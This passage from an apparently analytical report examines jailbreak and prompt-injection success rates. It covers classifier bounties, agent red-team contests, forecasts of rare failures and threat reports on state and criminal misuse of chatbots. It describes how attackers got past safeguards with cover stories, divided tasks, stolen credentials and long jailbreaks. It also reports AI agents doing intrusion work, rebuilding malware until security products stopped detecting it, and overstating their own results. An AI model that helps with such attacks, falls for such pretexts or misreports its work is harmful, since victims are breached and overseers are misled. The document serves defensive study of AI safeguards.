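| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one forbidden answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so individual forecasts could be far off. They improved with more data, and when the team used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

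A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The team sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained the key term. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. They correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50% three times out of four.

Another experiment used forecasts to predict whether an attacker with a fixed budget would do better by generating many queries with a cheap model or a tenth to a hundredth as many with a better one. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 cases, and in 79% of the cases where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. In one case, the better model's queries were stronger and improved faster as their number grew, but ten times as many queries from the cheap model produced the more effective attack.

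### What a small test set leaves out

The largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets. ChatGPT may receive roughly 4.3 billion prompts in a day, which is about 4.3 million times the size of a 1,000-query test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they have not tested it at that scale. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and none of their simulated attackers changed approach in response to a refusal.

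Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the amount of sampling needed to measure elicitation probabilities directly. They make a deliberately less safe version of the model, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. They can then estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimates also predicted the highest risks among queries the team had set aside, but this test was fairly easy because the team had split rewordings of the same questions at random, so most questions appeared in both groups, and the set-aside group was only about twice as large as the other.

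*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) poses a more serious challenge, tracing errors in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues to three main causes. The first is random variation, which affects every model. The second is that the highest scores may follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can push the forecast either way. The third is that the test set may contain no example of some rare, dangerous kind of prompt, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in a hundred million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, but about a hundred will appear among ten billion prompts in deployment.

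Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than a useful answer about a weapon, so the size of the error may be different for weapons requests. Still, the result suggests that these forecasts may also underestimate other failures with real users.

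The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In the two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The models tested had up to 8 billion parameters, and the training needs examples of the rare prompts. A developer won't have examples of a method that a state team has developed in secret. A forecast based on ordinary users' jailbreaks can estimate what a larger number of ordinary users will achieve, but it is little help in predicting that team's results.

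### Attempts before the fix

All these calculations treat the safeguards as fixed, but developers patch them. *Rapid Response* (2024) examines defences that block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples. The more people use a jailbreak, the easier those examples are to collect. The relevant number is therefore how many times people use a jailbreak before developers block it, which can be far smaller than the yearly total.

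A rough model shows the effect. Let u be the number of times a day that people use a method, d the chance that the developer notices any one use, and T the number of days needed for a fix. On average, the developer notices the method after 1/d uses, and another uT uses follow before the fix. If each use succeeds with probability p, then:

expected failures before the fix ≈ p × (1/d + uT)

Suppose that each use of a jailbreak has a 50% chance of working and a 1% chance of being noticed by the developer, who then takes a day to fix it. If a public jailbreak is used 10,000 times a day, the developer would notice it, on average, by the hundredth use, after about 15 minutes. The jailbreak would cause about 5,000 failures before the fix, compared with 1.8 million over a year without one. Nearly all of the 5,000 would occur after the developer had noticed the method, so a faster fix would help much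 more than better detection. Developers do not always respond this quickly, and some jailbreaks in 2023 kept working for months.

Now suppose that a small team uses an equally effective method once a day for 40 days. The chance that the developer never notices is 0.99^40, or 67%. Without any patching, the team could expect 20 successes, and the one-day fix would reduce that only to about 17. Better detection matters more here than a faster fix, because the developer can't patch a method it hasn't noticed.

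The small team's advantage depends on how it found the method. If it needed thousands of failed prompts on the same chatbot, each one also gave the developer a chance to notice the attack. The advantage is greatest when the team already has a working method and uses it sparingly.

Testers can misjudge how well patching works for a related reason. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers who find a universal jailbreak can immediately use it on every dangerous request in their set. The rest of a real attacker's project takes time, so the attacker may need only a few answers a day and could lose the jailbreak at the next update. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose updating the safeguards every 24 hours during tests, or sooner if a tester gets as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

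That protection works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. *Rapid Response* acknowledges that patching may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. The developer may block the method promptly after first detecting it and still be too late.

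## What skill and time add in controlled tests

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends partly on who makes it. Tests with human attackers can show how much, because the organisers know who took part, how many prompts they sent and roughly how long they worked. But skill, time and number of tries are hard to separate, because skilled people often work longer and send more prompts, and most organisers let participants decide when to stop.

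### Novices and experts against GPT-3.5

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or less counted as novices, and the other 46 as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other half worked without a language model. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card.

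The team scored the answers by hand and recorded each person's best and total scores. Experts did better on both. Some novices never got past a refusal, but many built working jailbreaks. Thirty-nine novices began by asking for the story, which never worked, and 21 of them then made small changes, which also failed. Those who then invented a pretext often succeeded. Their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, 41 of whom imitated jailbreaks already in circulation. Some novices invented a pretext the team had not seen before, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

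The experts' lead may not be due to skill alone. Sending more prompts gives a person more chances to raise both scores, and the participants rated their own expertise. The task was also easy by current standards. GPT-3.5 relied largely on refusal training, and a fake news story is a milder request than a weapon recipe.

Safeguards have changed considerably since then. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model blocked 14% of them with refusal training alone, and more than 95% after Anthropic added input and output classifiers. The prompts were a fixed set, so the test did not measure how well a determined person could do against the same classifiers.

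### Thousands of hours against safeguard classifiers

Anthropic ran two tests with people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a two-month bounty on a prototype. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, considering experience, available time and ethical judgment. The group included professional red teamers, academics and motivated newcomers, and 183 of them were active. Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025.

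| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours, all participants | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

In the bounty, a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that did so, though in nine of them the model answered more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the highest count was five questions for a single report and six for all of one participant's reports combined. Even by switching between jailbreaks, that participant would have been four questions short.

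Even the partial successes were weaker than they appeared. The best reports mostly exploited the automatic grader, either by rewording a question until it seemed harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Only four reports answered the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against versions of the system with different safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards because participants had often changed the question so much that the answer was no longer harmful.

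With that protection, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's public site, whereas the improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In the public challenge, nobody cleared all eight levels of the improved version in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their four methods universal and another borderline.

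Four of the 339 participants in the challenge, or about 1%, succeeded. The true share may be lower, because 339 is also the number who passed the first level, so it probably leaves out people who never got that far. Anthropic reports only the total hours that participants spent, so the four may have been more skilled than the rest or may have kept going longer. Their late success does not show which, because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, and these may have attracted better attackers or persuaded existing ones to work harder.

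These results do not establish that an open crowd beats a selected one, because the two groups faced different classifiers and questions. Challenge participants were graded instantly, while most bounty hunters got feedback once and could then resubmit. The difference between no universal jailbreaks and one is also too small to be strong evidence. If attackers in both tests found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, the bounty would have had about a 28% chance of finding none.

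Both tests also differed from a real attack. Someone trying to make a weapon has no grader and may learn whether an answer is good enough only by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, but the developer of a live service could investigate users who kept triggering them and patch the weaknesses those users found.

### How long a serious jailbreak takes to find

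Anthropic continued the bounties as it improved the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The older design checked questions and answers separately, and attackers beat it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in coded language. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question, which makes coded answers easier to spot. The two-stage system screens everything with an exchange classifier that needs little compute and sends suspicious cases to a stronger one. In the production system, the first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity.

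The team counted a jailbreak as serious if it answered more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Queries | Serious jailbreaks | Queries per serious jailbreak | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
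| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production system were no stronger than the separate classifiers, its testers would find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, and would have roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half the questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The guides probably helped attackers, which would raise the count of serious jailbreaks, but the new rewards gave them less reason to report partial successes, which would lower it. The combined effect is unclear.

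The people who found the four jailbreaks that got every question answered despite the separate classifiers reported spending 27 hours on average. The one such jailbreak of the exchange classifier reportedly took 100 hours. The only serious jailbreak of the production system reportedly took 30 of the estimated 1,736 hours that all participants spent attacking it.

The 30 hours cover only the person who succeeded, so they don't measure the total effort needed to break the system. Suppose that 58 equally skilled people each worked for 30 hours and one succeeded by luck. That person would report 30 hours or less, although the group had worked for 1,740. A highly skilled person who could repeat the result in another 30 hours would report the same figure. To distinguish luck from skill, a developer would need to know how long unsuccessful participants worked and whether the same people kept succeeding.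 Cunningham and colleagues report the number of jailbreaks but not how many people produced them, so the 13 against the separate classifiers could have come from many participants or only a few.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but according to a footnote, expert red teamers working outside the bounty found more than one. This is the clearest sign that expertise matters, but the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, so it is hard to say how much of their success was due to expertise and how much to the number of prompts their tools could send. Their success does show that a bounty in which no one finds a universal jailbreak can miss what better-equipped attackers can do.

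The time experts need to jailbreak a chatbot also varies widely between products. The testers in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* were far quicker than Anthropic's bounty hunters, but the two groups had different targets and rules, so the gap doesn't show how much they differed in skill.

The size of the prizes also limits these tests. The later bounties paid at most $25,000 to $35,000, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have found stronger attacks with a larger incentive. A well-funded team that badly wants the answers has no reason to stop when a bounty hunter's expected earnings no longer justify the work.

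Skill may also affect how useful a successful jailbreak is. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions, disguised with two methods that attackers had used to evade the classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards with a clumsy disguise may therefore receive bad advice without knowing it. The difference between the two methods suggests that a more skilled attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

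### Crowds against AI agents

The largest of these tests targeted agents, models that can use tools and take actions such as sending an email or buying a product. Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They tried to get the agents to do things such as leak another patient's medical records or sell insulin above the legal price. The contest awarded $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, speed and being first.

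More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29. Participants made every model fail and found a way to cause every forbidden behaviour. The average participant made roughly 900 attempts and had about 31 successes, but these averages show little about how evenly the successes were spread.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week follow-up contest with $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

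A small number of participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, which Dziemian and colleagues attribute to skill. This is evidence of skill only if those participants also succeeded more often per attempt, because someone who makes ten times as many attempts as another participant, at the same success rate, will have ten times as many successes.

Over the contest's three weeks, successes on every model rose roughly in line with attempts. The success rate should have climbed if participants as a group had been getting much better with practice, and fallen if they had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses. It did neither, though new scenarios and changes in who was taking part could have hidden either effect.

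Similar numbers of people attacked most of the models, but success rates differed widely. Attackers succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 (one in 200) and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (about one in 12). Switching between these two models therefore changed the expected number of successful attacks as much as a seventeenfold change in the number of attempts would.

Participants had advantages that real attackers often lack. They could see the conversation where they were inserting their instructions, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, which ruled out attacks that build up gradually. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often agents fail in use.

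Once someone has found a good attack, others can use it without the same skill. The organisers of the 2025 contest selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one query per behaviour, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries per behaviour, the figure approached 100% for most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on other models, so less skilled people can take an attack that an expert developed against a strong model and use it on weaker ones.

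### Defences and attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks can still fail when attackers study it and change their methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied stronger, adaptive attacks to published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past them. Dziemian and colleagues, summarising this work, say that such attacks can easily beat defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

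The study also included a human competition with ten models and five defences. Participants wrote hidden instructions for AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents. The shortest successful prompt for each challenge earned $200, and competitors could take that prize by finding a shorter one. The top scorer received $8,000 and the runner-up $3,500. These rules rewarded people for refining their attacks, much as a patient attacker does with a single target.

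A 0% success rate for a fixed list of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a skilled attacker. It is better evidence that the defence will stop people who copy jailbreaks from a forum, provided the list resembles what they copy. A defence that performs well against most of the traffic to a public chatbot can still perform badly against the few people who examine how it works.

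These tests still leave out the developer's reply, since the developer of a live service can block a method after noticing it.

### When a model supplies the skill

Attackers can now get some of their expertise from language models. Several people in Anthropic's bounty used other models to help develop their attacks. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between participants with ChatGPT's help and those without it, although with 46 people in each group they could have missed a moderate effect. Nine participants asked ChatGPT to write the entire jailbreak, and it refused. Others had more success asking for only part of a prompt or for help with the wording.

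Automation worked much better. Yu and colleagues took 766 prompts that had failed in the study and had one model rewrite them repeatedly while another scored the results. The system turned 729 of them, or 95%, into prompts that produced harmful content, without requiring any more skill from the people who wrote the originals. This early system was tested on GPT-3.5-generation models, so the 95% is not a reliable estimate for a chatbot with modern classifiers.

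How much an attacking model helps may depend on the capability gap, the difference in ability between that model and its target. The agent contests offer little support for the idea that target models become harder to break simply by becoming more capable, which would give developers hope of staying ahead by releasing better ones. When the organisers of the 2025 contest replayed successful attacks, they found quite different success rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, which have similar capabilities. GPT-4.5 was not proportionally safer than the much smaller GPT-4o. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between capability and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack.

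People wrote the attacks in these comparisons, so the results measure only the target's side of the gap. Still, they give a developer little reason to expect that a more capable chatbot will resist a more capable attacking model without better safeguards. Access to such a model also makes success depend less on personal skill, because a novice with a good automated system may send prompts as effective as an expert's and can send many more of them. The main limits are then the cost of running the system and how quickly the developer notices it.

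### Which success rates can be compared

Comparing these tests by their headline percentages would be misleading, because the success rate depends on what successes are divided by. In the 2025 agent contest, dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%, but the organisers reported an overall attack success rate of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions, which can contain many attempts. In the follow-up, participants succeeded in 3.2% of attempts but in 12.8% of the attacks they chose to submit for judging.

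The figures of 3.4% in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026 do not show that agents barely improved, because the follow-up used different models and scenarios, removed duplicate attacks, allowed only indirect prompt injection and usually required concealment. In the 2025 contest, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, so a change in the mix of attacks could shift the average a long way even if every model stayed the same.

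The replayed bounty prompts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's paired classifiers, and contest participants succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. These identical rates are unrelated, because the first concerns detailed answers about weapons and the second concerns hidden instructions that make an agent misbehave.

In their critique of attack success rates, Nguyen and colleagues show that the choice of judge alone can reverse a ranking. They tested eight attacks on 50 forbidden requests and three small open-weight models, which makes 150 cases for each attack. One judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase. The other was a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The results for three of the attacks were:

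| Attack | No refusal phrase | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| Wrapping it in a layered story | 66.0% | 37.3% |
| Using persuasion | 62.0% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the three by one standard and last by the other. Of the 50 final answers to translated requests that the team checked, 31 only translated the request back into English. The stricter judge may also have faults, because nobody had validated it on these answers and the same model had helped write the persuasive prompts. The team ran the full experiment only once, so it does not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

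A fair comparison needs the same definition of success, the same requests, the same number of tries, the same target settings and the same attacker access to tools and feedback. By that standard, the four classifier bounties are only roughly comparable with one another, and none can be ranked against the agent contests or the study of 92 people. Comparisons between models within one agent contest are sounder, though participants could still move their effort from one model to another.

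### Does skill predict failure better than the number of tries?

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows that persistence alone can work better than a clever prompt against a weakly protected model. They sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak, so the attack took almost no skill. When they sent each request once, their stricter judge found no successes. When they sent each one 100 times without changing a word, it found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. The best of the eight designed attacks reached only 30% on the same model, though with far fewer tries.

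The results for agents fall in between. About 3% of attempts succeeded, so an average contest participant needed about 30 tries to succeed once. A few participants did much better than others, but ordinary ones could expect to succeed if they kept trying.

Against strong classifiers, bounty participants sent tens or hundreds of thousands of queries for each serious jailbreak, and most participants probably never found one. The claim that sophistication is the better predictor of failure has its best support here, because experts with automated tools broke a system that a large paid crowd had not fully broken. But those experts also put in a great deal of effort, and nobody has shown that they would have succeeded with the same number of queries as the crowd.

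The claim is weaker if it is about how sophisticated each attacker is. The replayed contest attacks still worked when used by people who had not invented them. For a well-protected chatbot, attacker skill is therefore most useful for predicting when the first failure will happen. Once a working method is public, the number of people who use it before it is fixed predicts how many failures follow better than skill does.

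Participants in the study of 92 people, the classifier bounties and both agent contests decided for themselves how long to keep trying. Measuring the effect of skill would take an experiment in which novices and experts attack the same guarded model with equal time and equal numbers of tries. Some people in each group would have an automated attacker to help them. The organisers would publish everyone's attempts and successes, including the attempts of people who found nothing.

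## What state-linked operators have done with public chatbots

Most of what is known about how state-linked operators use chatbots comes from threat reports, in which developers describe accounts they have investigated and banned. These reports describe plenty of skilled hacking but very little skilled jailbreaking, even though a government could afford a team like the experts who beat Anthropic's classifiers.

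Running a hacking campaign and getting a chatbot to help with it take different skills. A team that can plant spyware on a minister's phone may know nothing about safeguard classifiers, and it doesn't need to if a plausible excuse is enough to get the chatbot's help. A sophisticated intrusion is therefore weak evidence that its operators were skilled at jailbreaking.

### Google's reports, 2025 to 2026

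Google can link some Gemini accounts to government-backed hacking groups because it already tracks those groups' servers and other technical traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers such groups from more than 20 countries. Iranian groups used Gemini the most, and Google saw only limited use by Russian groups.

Most of these users had little reason to attack the safeguards, because they asked for translations, help with error messages, details of publicly known software flaws and background on defence organisations. Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. Google saw only a handful of jailbreaks, and any forum user could have made them. Some operators pasted in a public jailbreak with an added line asking for malicious code. Others reworded a refused request or sent it again.

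Google reports that all these attempts failed. One group used a copied jailbreak to get harmless code for converting text from one format to another, but Gemini refused a follow-up request for the same code in a different programming language. The group then used another public jailbreak to ask for a program that floods a website with traffic. When Gemini refused, the operator abandoned the session.

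By November 2025, some operators had found that a cover story worked better than a direct request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked operator who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that had already been broken into. Gemini refused, but it gave useful advice when the operator asked again and claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal competition to break into practice systems. The operator then used the same story for requests about phishing and other attacks.

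TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state group also known as MuddyWater, claimed to be a student finishing a university project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google does not report how often these pretexts worked. The group also pasted in one of its own scripts, which contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and this helped Google disrupt the campaign.

These cover stories are jailbreaks in the sense used here, but they exploit a different weakness than elaborate forum prompts do. Google notes that the same questions would be harmless coming from a real contestant. A developer that blocked all such questions would also turn away students and security professionals, so the operator only has to resemble a legitimate user.

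In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that the Chinese group APT31 had posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific US targets. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week, but Gemini refused its attempts to build tools that broke Google's rules. Google also reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed groups it tracked during 2025. It evidently meant attacks on the models themselves, such as attempts to copy their abilities, because the same update describes these groups misusing Gemini.

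The May update, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes similar role-play by UNC2814, which presented itself or the model as a security expert while researching flaws in routers and other devices. Google calls this technique simple and considers another experiment more sophisticated. In that experiment, operators gave a model a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases so that it would analyse code more like an expert. The collection could improve the model's answers only once the model had agreed to help.

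The same update reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts. Google describes them as automated analysis of known software flaws and checks on whether attack code worked. The prompts far outnumber all the jailbreaks in the January 2025 report, but they show that a state group can use a chatbot on a large scale, not that it wore down the model's refusals by asking repeatedly.

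### GTG-1002: a simple pretext for a large campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

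The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. They built a framework that divided each intrusion into jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

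The operators needed much less ingenuity to get Claude to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. The framework made this story more believable by splitting the work into small jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. But running many agents in parallel also requires dividing the work, so it is unclear how much of the design was meant to deceive Claude.

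The group also used fairly ordinary hacking tools, mostly open-source programs for testing security, and wrote custom software mainly to connect them. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The handful of successes among 30 targets shows how often the group got into other organisations' systems. It is not an attack success rate for Claude's safeguards, because Claude could help fully with an intrusion that still failed. The campaign succeeded against the safeguards if it counts as a single attempt. A success rate per request can't be calculated, because Anthropic does not report how many of the thousands of requests Claude refused.

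The campaign's size also helped to expose it. The cover story had got the operators past the refusals, but at its busiest the campaign sent thousands of requests, at rates of several a second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent and banning accounts as it found them.

### GTG-20006: skilled spying, unknown jailbreaks

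The operators in Anthropic's other main case showed much greater hacking skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

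Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, so it could redirect guests to its own servers and offer them malicious software for Windows, Android and Apple devices.

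The group used Claude at every stage of its operation. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents changed and rebuilt the software until the product no longer detected it. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Security companies normally make spies' work harder by detecting their tools, but this automation made those tools much easier to replace.

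Anthropic does not explain how GTG-20006 got Claude to do any of this. The operators may have used a cover story, made each request look harmless, or found a jailbreak that Anthropic chose not to describe. The case is strong evidence that they are skilled at espionage, but it gives almost no evidence of how well they can defeat safeguards.

Anthropic gives more detail about refusals in a smaller case, in which a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. Anthropic considers the operation state-directed and linked the operator to an influence organisation reportedly controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service. When Claude objected to scoring the station's staff on political loyalty, the operator gave the criterion a neutral name and kept the scores. Claude also refused to name real people as militants in material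 meant to provoke security forces into acting against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. State backing had given the operator a radio audience, but the operator responded to refusals with the sort of rewording that any user might try.

### Choosing a less guarded model

A capable team can avoid much of the difficulty of jailbreaking by using a model with weaker safeguards. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government favour models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. Its chief analyst said these models were relatively powerful and had few restrictions on hacking, while Western models were in demand but had safeguards that took much more effort to get past.

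In 2025, Russia's APT28, one of the best-known state hacking groups, used malware against Ukraine that prompted Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to write commands for collecting documents, according to Google. The malware needed no jailbreak because each request looked like routine computer administration, which left little for a safeguard to block.

Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes research by the security company Hunt.io into a suspected China-linked operation that used both Claude Code and DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times, a Chinese company that sells hacking software asked ChatGPT for help during an attack on a Western think tank. The company wanted to build a tool to decrypt a stolen copy of an employee's Signal messages. Researchers outside OpenAI found this case in screenshots on a public shared drive.

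If the strictest chatbots drive skilled teams to other models, the developers of those chatbots will have fewer sophisticated attempts to report. Fewer reports would therefore not necessarily mean that the teams were less active.

### Criminals and hacktivists

Attackers with no known link to a government use many of the same methods. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro, who claimed to be an authorised security tester, much as GTG-1002 had done with Claude. Over more than 200 sessions in March and April 2026, bandcampro used Gemini to control eight computers in a dental clinic and reach its patient database. Researchers at TrendAI found that Gemini wrote all the code and did about 90% of the troubleshooting.

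The attacker who breached Mexican government systems reportedly used more than 1,000 prompts. That is persistent compared with a typical forum user, but the total does not show how many prompts the chatbot refused or how many were ordinary technical questions.

Anthropic's September report also covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. In some intrusions, the affiliates stole the victims' credentials for AI services. They used one of them for about three weeks, which gave them computing power at someone else's expense and made their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

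A French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, worked entirely through stolen credentials for a month. The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to get into at least four sites. The attacks breached at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list.

*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, November 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Malbear Labs calls Operation Snowball. An agent running on a DeepSeek model spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. The operator, who wrote in Chinese, set limits on the targets but otherwise sent brief messages, often just telling the agent to continue or stop. Malbear considered the evidence consistent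 with a Chinese-origin operator but did not link the campaign to a government.

The agent's instructions included a jailbreak of about 78,000 characters. Malbear found no refusals in more than 70 session transcripts. The jailbreak may have been very effective, or the model's safeguards may have been so weak that a much shorter prompt, or none, would have worked. Nobody has reported a comparison. Some of the damage is also uncertain, because the claim that the agent reached millions of patient records comes from the agent's own reports, and such reports can be exaggerated.

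The cases look like this side by side:

| Operation | Attribution | How the operator got the model's help | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Posed as security testers and divided up the work | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| GTG-20006 | Consistent with Russian state espionage | Not disclosed | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| bandcampro | Lone criminal | Posed as a security tester | Eight computers in one clinic |
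| ShinyHunters affiliates | Suspected criminal group | Stolen credentials in some attacks, otherwise not disclosed | Data from about 200 organisations in one theft |
| French-speaking hacktivist | One politically motivated person | Stolen credentials, otherwise not disclosed | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| Operation Snowball | Chinese-origin operator, no state link found | Very long jailbreak on a DeepSeek model | Telecoms provider and 13 hosted organisations attacked |

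The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, probably a higher share than GTG-1002 did. But a think tank's website may be much easier to break into than a large technology company, so the higher share does not show that the hacktivist was more skilled. Where it is known how attackers got chatbots to help, the method does not distinguish state-linked operators from others. The same pretext worked for a government-backed team attacking major companies and for one man attacking a dentist.

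### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can mislead because investigators tend to write up the dramatic ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together ratings of the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm.

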